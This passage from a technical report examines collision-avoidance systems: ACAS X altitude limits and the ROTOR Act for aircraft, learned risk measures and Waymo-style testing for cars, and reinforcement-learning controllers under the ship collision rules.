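Changing the limit could matter much more. When the investigators lowered it to 300 ft in simulation, the risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) fell by more than 90%, according to Wagner. The risk fell by more than half with a development version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter and the jet's TCAS II unchanged. These results apply to a particular kind of encounter and are not risk ratios for general traffic. A lower limit would produce more advisories during landing, when a needless climb means abandoning the approach.

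The NTSB took account of this in its recommendations, which it compared with the House bill in February 2026. It asks the FAA to study whether lower limits are feasible, and to require them only if the study shows they are safe. It also recommends ACAS X for all new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and as a retrofit on existing ones. The FAA or Congress would have to require these changes, because the NTSB can only recommend them.

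### What Congress has agreed

On 7 December 2026, House and Senate negotiators announced a final version of the ROTOR Act, which combines two earlier bills. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that the bill would require aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out to have working ADS-B In by the end of 2031. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it.

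The requirement covers commercial, military and private aircraft, with exclusions for some special and experimental ones. Larger passenger aircraft would need a receiver integrated with the cockpit equipment, not a portable one. IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026) adds that some operators could ask for up to two more years to install the integrated system. The FAA would have a year from enactment to propose the detailed rule.

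The bill also narrows the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their positions. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), routine and training flights would no longer qualify. The change would also help ACAS Xa track those aircraft accurately.

The bill as Walsh describes it calls only for an FAA plan to advance ACAS X, which is much less than the NTSB recommended. The House's earlier bill would have required a study of lower altitude limits and a committee to consider which aircraft should carry ACAS Xa, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Side-by-Side Comparison of Aviation Safety Bills*. The NTSB had criticised even this as inadequate, because a committee's findings are not a requirement.

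The deadline applies only to the ADS-B In receiver, so an airline could comply fully with the new law and keep TCAS II. Some may choose to replace TCAS II when they fit the receiver, since ACAS Xa already uses ADS-B In and the aircraft will be in the workshop anyway.

### Watching advisories in service

Once ACAS Xa is flying, it will automatically broadcast a message describing each resolution advisory and the intruder, as TCAS II already does. Katz and colleagues name the FAA, EUROCONTROL, airlines and equipment makers among those who analyse these messages. The FAA's TCAS Operational Performance Assessment programme combines them with tracks of nearby aircraft, so analysts can reconstruct the encounter and judge whether the advisory was needed.

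This monitoring showed how often TCAS II's rules conflicted with the way controllers use the airspace, and ACAS X's developers used that knowledge to reduce needless alerts. If analysts find a fault in ACAS Xa, they can recommend a change to the logic, to pilots' training or to the procedures that produce the encounters.

The first years of service will provide little data. In EUROCONTROL's study, ACAS Xa issued about 53 advisories per million flight hours. At that rate, a hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would produce about 16 advisories a year. If a fault affected one advisory in a hundred, analysts would expect to wait about six years for a single example. TCAS II would produce about 41 advisories a year on the same flights, so the new logic's lower advisory rate, which pilots will welcome, also makes it slower to check.

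Analysts also can't use reports of advisories to find encounters in which the system should have alerted and didn't. In EUROCONTROL's analysis, ACAS Xa issued no corrective advisory in some very close encounters, and such encounters might produce no message in service. Encounters below the altitude limits, where the Washington collision happened, might not produce one either. Analysts have to look for these cases in radar and ADS-B tracks.

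The NTSB found that the Army's safety staff had not recognised close encounters between helicopters and airliners around Washington. It has asked the FAA to define a close encounter in measurable terms and to publish a database of them. According to the NTSB, the FAA already has the necessary data. The database would be particularly useful for ACAS Xa because it would include encounters in which the system issued no alert.

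### Approving a new table

Katz and colleagues point out that manufacturers can update the ACAS X logic by uploading a new table. Computing a table is also quick.

Approving a new table takes far longer. The designers first have to change the costs or the models and repeat the simulations. The committees then review the results and publish a revised standard, and the FAA and EASA update their approval documents. Each manufacturer has to show that its unit works with the new table before airlines can install it. If the lookup program doesn't need to change, much of the evidence about its code still applies, but the safety evidence may not, because changing one cost can alter advisories anywhere in the table.

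The effects of a change are easier to find in a table. A program can compare the old and new versions and list every grid point where the preferred advisory differs, which gives engineers a place to start their simulations. Retraining a network can change its advisories anywhere, including between grid points, so engineers would also need to repeat the proofs or rebuild the safety net.

If the new table corrects a serious fault, authorities must also decide whether to make it compulsory. Europe took about fifteen years to get from the first warning about TCAS II's reversal fault to a fix on all large aeroplanes. A new table could shorten the programming work, but committees would still have to agree on it and airlines would have to install it. Until every airline had done so, aircraft with the old and new tables would meet in the same airspace, so engineers would have to simulate those encounters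 too.

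## Applying learned risk models to cars and ships

Automatic emergency braking in cars started from almost the same hand-written rule as TCAS II. The car warns the driver or brakes when tau, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, falls below a threshold. Road engineers call tau "time to collision", and *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) traces it to work by Hayward in 1972. The measure is quick to calculate, has a clear physical meaning and needs no training data.

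Suppose a car is 20 m behind a slower one and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 2 seconds. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the system waits another half second and brakes when the gap is 15 m. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 m/s², removes the closing speed within 6.25 m, which leaves a gap of 8.75 m.

The same threshold fails at higher speeds. Removing a closing speed v at a deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, so braking must start while the time to collision is at least v/2a. That is 0.6 seconds at 10 m/s but 1.9 seconds at 30 m/s. A wet road that halves the deceleration doubles both times. A threshold of 1.5 seconds therefore leaves a wide margin at 10 m/s on a dry road and enough time on a wet one, but it is too late at 30 m/s on either. Raising the threshold to suit fast traffic would cause more needless braking in slow traffic.

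### What a single time leaves out

The simplest systems calculate time to collision only for objects already in the car's path, so they may not calculate one for a crossing pedestrian until it is almost too late. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s and a pedestrian 20 m ahead is walking towards the road at 1.5 m/s, 3 m from the centre of the car's path. Both will reach the same point in 2 seconds. If the path is 2 m wide, the pedestrian enters it after 1.3 seconds, when the car is 6.7 m away. The car needs 6.25 m to stop even if the brakes act instantly.

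The rule can also brake unnecessarily. A driver who is about to overtake may be 20 m behind the next car and closing at 10 m/s, as in the first example. Moving 2 m sideways at 4 m/s² takes one second, so this driver can safely wait another second before steering.

Time to collision also shows no danger when two cars travel at the same speed, however close they are. If both are travelling at 30 m/s with a 10 m gap, and the rear driver brakes as hard as the car ahead but one second later, the rear car needs 30 m more road to stop and hits the car ahead. TCAS II uses a modified tau for a similar reason.

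Better formulas can fix some of this without machine learning. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) measures risk by the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent the collision. In the first example, braking would require 2.5 m/s², but moving 2 m sideways would require only about 1 m/s², so the risk is lower than the time to collision suggests. However, a formula of this kind cannot show whether the driver intends to steer.

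### Learning risk from ordinary driving

Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, replace the fixed threshold with a measure of how unusual a gap is. They train a neural network on ordinary driving to estimate which gaps people keep in a given context, such as a particular combination of speeds and directions. Some versions also consider the weather and the last few seconds of movement. The risk score is

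M = log₁₀[ln 0.5 / ln P(S > s)]

where s is the current gap and P(S > s) is the probability that a gap in the same context would be larger. A typical (median) gap scores 0. If only 1% of gaps would be smaller, the score is 1.84, and if only 0.1% would be, it is 2.84. One version treats scores above 2.52 as dangerous, which means that only about one gap in 480 would be smaller.

The network can learn from any amount of normal traffic because it needs no examples of crashes. But it learns what is usual, which may differ from what is safe. Where most drivers follow too closely, a short gap will get a low risk score.

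The researchers tested the measure on 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes, recorded by instrumented cars in a large driving study. They trained the main version only on lane changes filmed by drones over German motorways, so the test was a demanding one. The table compares it with three formulas that also allow for sideways motion:

| Measure | Area under precision-recall curve | Correct alerts when catching at least 90% of events | Median warning |
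|---|---|---|---|
| Learned measure | 0.900 | 81% | 2.60 s |
| Emergency index | 0.842 | 54% | 2.26 s |
| Anticipated collision time | 0.824 | 80% | 2.78 s |
| Two-dimensional time to collision | 0.818 | 67% | 2.83 s |

(The area summarises accuracy over all thresholds, and a perfect measure would score 1. The warning times are for each measure's most accurate threshold.)

The learned measure was the most accurate, though two of the formulas warned slightly earlier. Its advantage came from sideways conflicts. In a separate comparison by event type, a version with more context scored 0.771 for vehicles in adjacent lanes, against 0.698 for time to collision. For rear-end conflicts it scored 0.858, slightly below time to collision at 0.869. Only 31 events involved a pedestrian, cyclist or animal, too few to show whether the measure would protect them.

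The test also understated how common false alerts would be on the road, because it had 2,591 dangerous periods and only 3,777 safe ones. The published precision implies that the learned measure, when set to catch 90% of the dangerous periods, would also alert in about 14% of the safe ones. If one interaction in 1,000 were dangerous, the measure would give more than 150 false alerts for every correct one. Drivers would soon switch off such a system, so a usable one would need a much higher threshold and would miss more dangerous periods.

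The choice of test events probably made all the measures look better than they are, too. The recordings did not show which road user caused each event, so the researchers decided this by a vote among the measures under test and dropped events without sufficient agreement.

A physical calculation can also limit a network's output. In *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate a required safety time from the driver's reaction time, the closing speed and the available braking. A network can then adjust the median of this time for the context, but only to between half and double the calculated value.

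A second network output then corrects the final risk for each nearby road user, again within limits. The limits are wide enough to turn a risk of 10% into anything from 1.5% to 45%. They make the score easier to interpret but do not prove that it is right. The method also needs data on what happened after each moment, so it can be used to compare recorded drives but not to warn a driver.

### Training a controller with a risk measure

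*iPrism* (Cui, Jha and colleagues, 2024) uses a risk measure to train a controller that brakes or accelerates when it predicts danger. The measure is based on how much other vehicles limit the car's escape routes. A program calculates how much of the road the car could safely reach in the next few seconds, with and without the other vehicles. If they reduce that space from 100 units to 30, the risk is 0.7, and if they leave no escape route, the risk is 1.

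The controller learns by deep reinforcement learning, which rewards it for low risk and progress towards the destination and penalises it for intervening. On the road, the trained network chooses an action directly from three camera images in 0.012 seconds. The risk measure does not trigger the controller there, because calculating it took 0.61 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel 8 m.

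The researchers tested the controller in the driving simulator CARLA. They created 4,810 dangerous scenarios of five types, based on US statistics of what happens before crashes. An existing driving agent, called Learning by Cheating, drove the car and had accidents in four of the five types. The researchers then repeated these with their controller added, and repeated three of them with a conventional controller that brakes on time to collision:

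| Scenario | Accidents without a controller | Prevented by learned controller | Prevented by time-to-collision controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car from behind cuts in | 519 | 252 (49%) | 0 |
| Car ahead in next lane cuts in | 170 | 167 (98%) | 0 |
| Car ahead slows down | 118 | 103 (87%) | 108 (92%) |
| Car approaches from behind in same lane | 770 | 282 (37%) | Not in the comparison |

Cui and colleagues report that the learned controller prevented 67.8% of the accidents and the conventional one 30.7%. Both figures are averages of the percentages for each scenario type, but the learned controller's average includes a type that the conventional controller's leaves out. In the three types that both faced, the learned controller prevented 522 of 807 accidents (65%) and the conventional one 108 (13%). The learned controller's advantage is therefore larger than in the reported averages, but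 all of it comes from cut-ins, where the other car enters the path too late for the conventional controller. The conventional controller did slightly better when the car ahead slowed down.

This result depended on including the risk measure in the reward. Without it, the reinforcement-learning controller prevented only six of the 689 cut-in accidents.

The researchers trained the controller on one scenario of each type and tested it on variations of the same type, so the results provide little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar dangers. In a harder test that combined a cut-in with a roundabout and used a different driving agent, it prevented only 19% of the accidents. No scenario included a threat from a pedestrian. They also do not report how often the controller intervened needlessly or caused a new accident, both of which aviation engineers would count before accepting such a system.

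### Testing against an attentive driver

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, compares its system with a simulated human driver. The simulated driver is sober and always watching the danger, a standard that no real driver meets all the time. Its response times come from recordings of human drivers. In each scenario, Waymo simulates the driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best result.

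The tests cover emergencies that another road user starts, such as a car running a red light. Engineers group the scenarios by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. In every group, Waymo's system must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the simulated driver, so a good result with cars can't offset a poor one with cyclists. Waymo also gives the simulated driver faster response times in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the standard stricter.

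Engineers take scenarios from crash records, human driving studies and Waymo's own driving. Before expanding from suburban Phoenix to San Francisco, they found that large groups of pedestrians were 50 times more common there, so they added scenarios in which someone suddenly steps out of a crowd. They favour scenarios that a slightly slower simulated driver would fail, because scenarios that every driver passes or every driver fails do not distinguish good performance from bad. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur in traffic, so the results cannot give a crash rate, unlike those from simulations that draw from an encounter model.

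All the scored tests run in simulation, mostly with sensor data recorded on a test track. To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with soft dummies and requires the simulator to show at least as many collisions as occur on the track. The check is useful but covers only pedestrians and cyclists, because Waymo cannot safely crash into real cars.

The simulated driver is a fairly demanding standard. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, it removed 84% of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo has reported 93% for its own system in the same kind of test. Both figures come from the company, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the scenarios and metrics of its collision avoidance tests as proprietary. Outsiders cannot write and test their own version of Waymo's system, as EUROCONTROL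 could with ACAS Xa on European traffic.

The tests also leave out some of the harm that an evasive manoeuvre can cause. For example, they do not estimate the risk that a following car will hit a car that brakes for a pedestrian. Waymo covers sensor failures and emergencies that its own car starts in other parts of its safety programme.

A collision in January 2026 shows another limit of the comparison. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child had come out from behind a double-parked SUV, and police reported no injuries, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). In *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive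 human would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

That is a large difference in impact speed, but the comparison starts with both drivers at 17 mph. With the same braking over the same distance, a car approaching at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child (17² − 6² is about 15.9²). A careful person passing a school at drop-off time might have been driving that slowly. A test of emergency responses cannot show whether the car should have slowed down earlier.

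*Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Nuro, another developer of automated driving, that replaces the single simulated driver with a range of possible responses. If 20% of the likely responses end in an injury, 30% in property damage and 50% in no collision, the encounter counts as 0.2 of an injury crash and 0.3 of a property-damage crash. EUROCONTROL's analysts treat altimeter error similarly. Across more than 300 reconstructed crashes and near-crashes, the total predicted by Nuro's method was within 1% of the actual number of collisions. Nuro's driving system reduced the estimated collision risk by 62% compared with the modelled human responses.

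Even an accurate comparison with human drivers can hide why an automated car is safer and who is harmed. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give the example of an automated car that is safer than the average car only because it has emergency braking. Its computer might drive worse than a person would in the same car. They also argue that fewer deaths overall would not justify transferring risk to pedestrians or children. A fair comparison is therefore with a sober driver in an equally modern car on the same roads, with separate results for each group of road users.

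### A published safety case, and the standards

SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian braking system that a Swedish research project built to demonstrate a complete safety case for a learned component. When its radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes only if the network finds one. If a separate check rejects the image as too different from the training data, the car does not brake automatically, because the human driver is still responsible. This check reduces needless braking, but it could also reject a real pedestrian who looks unusual.

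SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that connects the safety requirements for the whole system to requirements for the training data, the network and the tests. Other researchers can inspect every step, which is rare for road vehicles. The evidence applies only to a simulator and a deliberately simple set of driving conditions, so the safety case shows how to construct such an argument but does not justify using SMIRK on the road.

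International standards cover different aspects of the safety of such systems. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without a fault, such as a camera system failing to recognise a person carrying a large box. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI components, including their training data and monitoring after release. ISO 34502 describes scenario-based testing, which may compare a system with a competent and careful human driver, much as Waymo does.

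These standards describe a process and do not supply any logic. Some regulations set a required result. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in at a steady speed after a short period in view, if the time to collision at that moment is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in m/s. This is the braking formula from the first example, with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. At 10 m/s the limit is 1.2 seconds. Manufacturers can meet it with hand-written rules or a neural network.

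In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, including a 2024 emergency braking rule that includes tests for pedestrians in darkness. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle, and the EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to that approval system. None of these rules provides a common decision table like the one in the ACAS X standard.

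### Which aviation methods carry over

Aircraft logic can be compact because engineers agree on a few variables that describe an encounter. The prototype ACAS Xu networks take five numbers as input, while a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers. A car also has to deal with cyclists, parked vans, junctions and people who change their minds, and each company represents these differently in its software.

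| Method | What it can do for cars | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation from an encounter model | Estimate crash rates and compare software versions | Modelling many road users who react to one another |
| Adaptive stress testing | Search for the likeliest failures, using the real software | Simulated images may hide or invent camera errors |
| Proved safe regions | Check braking and steering once positions and speeds are known | Assumptions about what other people will do |
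| Network verification | Prove properties of small networks that take a few measurements | No simple bounds describe every image of a pedestrian |
| Safety net over a full grid | Correct a small component with few inputs | Far too many possible images to list |
| Run-time monitor | Override an unsafe steering or braking command | It may rely on the same mistaken camera data |

The methods work best on the list of objects, with positions and speeds, that the camera software produces from images. Engineers could then prove, for example, that the car always brakes in time for a pedestrian on that list. The proof would not cover a pedestrian whom the camera software missed, so the safety case would need separate evidence about perception. Aircraft have a milder form of this problem because transponders usually report identity and altitude directly.

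Cars have much more accident data than airliners. Koopman and Widen cite a US rate of about one death per 74 million miles. By the same calculation as for airliners, showing with 95% confidence that a new system is no worse would take about 222 million miles without a death. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would cover that in less than a year, whereas airliners would need 26 years. Injuries and minor crashes are more common than deaths, so they give useful results sooner.

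The calculation assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same. Frequent software updates weaken the evidence from earlier miles, and a faulty update could affect every car in the fleet at once. Risk also depends on the type of road. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types.

### Ships

The 1972 COLREGs, the internationally agreed collision rules for ships, rely on trained mariners to interpret them. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both should turn to starboard (right). When they cross, the one with the other on its starboard side must give way, and the other should at first keep its course and speed. The rules define overtaking precisely, as approaching from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other vessel's beam, but the requirements to act "in ample time" and to observe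 good seamanship are imprecise. Researchers who train ship controllers by reinforcement learning therefore have to turn these phrases into numerical penalties, such as one for turning to port in a head-on encounter. They commonly test the controllers in simulated head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, including a standard set of 22 called the Imazu problems, and measure how close the ships come and whether each manoeuvre followed the rules. A good score shows that the controller follows the researchers' numerical version of the rules, which an experienced mariner might dispute. The tests also need ships that break the rules, because a vessel that should keep its course must still act if the other fails to give way. As with the two crews over Überlingen, the other party may not act as expected, and a controller trained only with ships that follow the rules may wait too long for it to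 give way.
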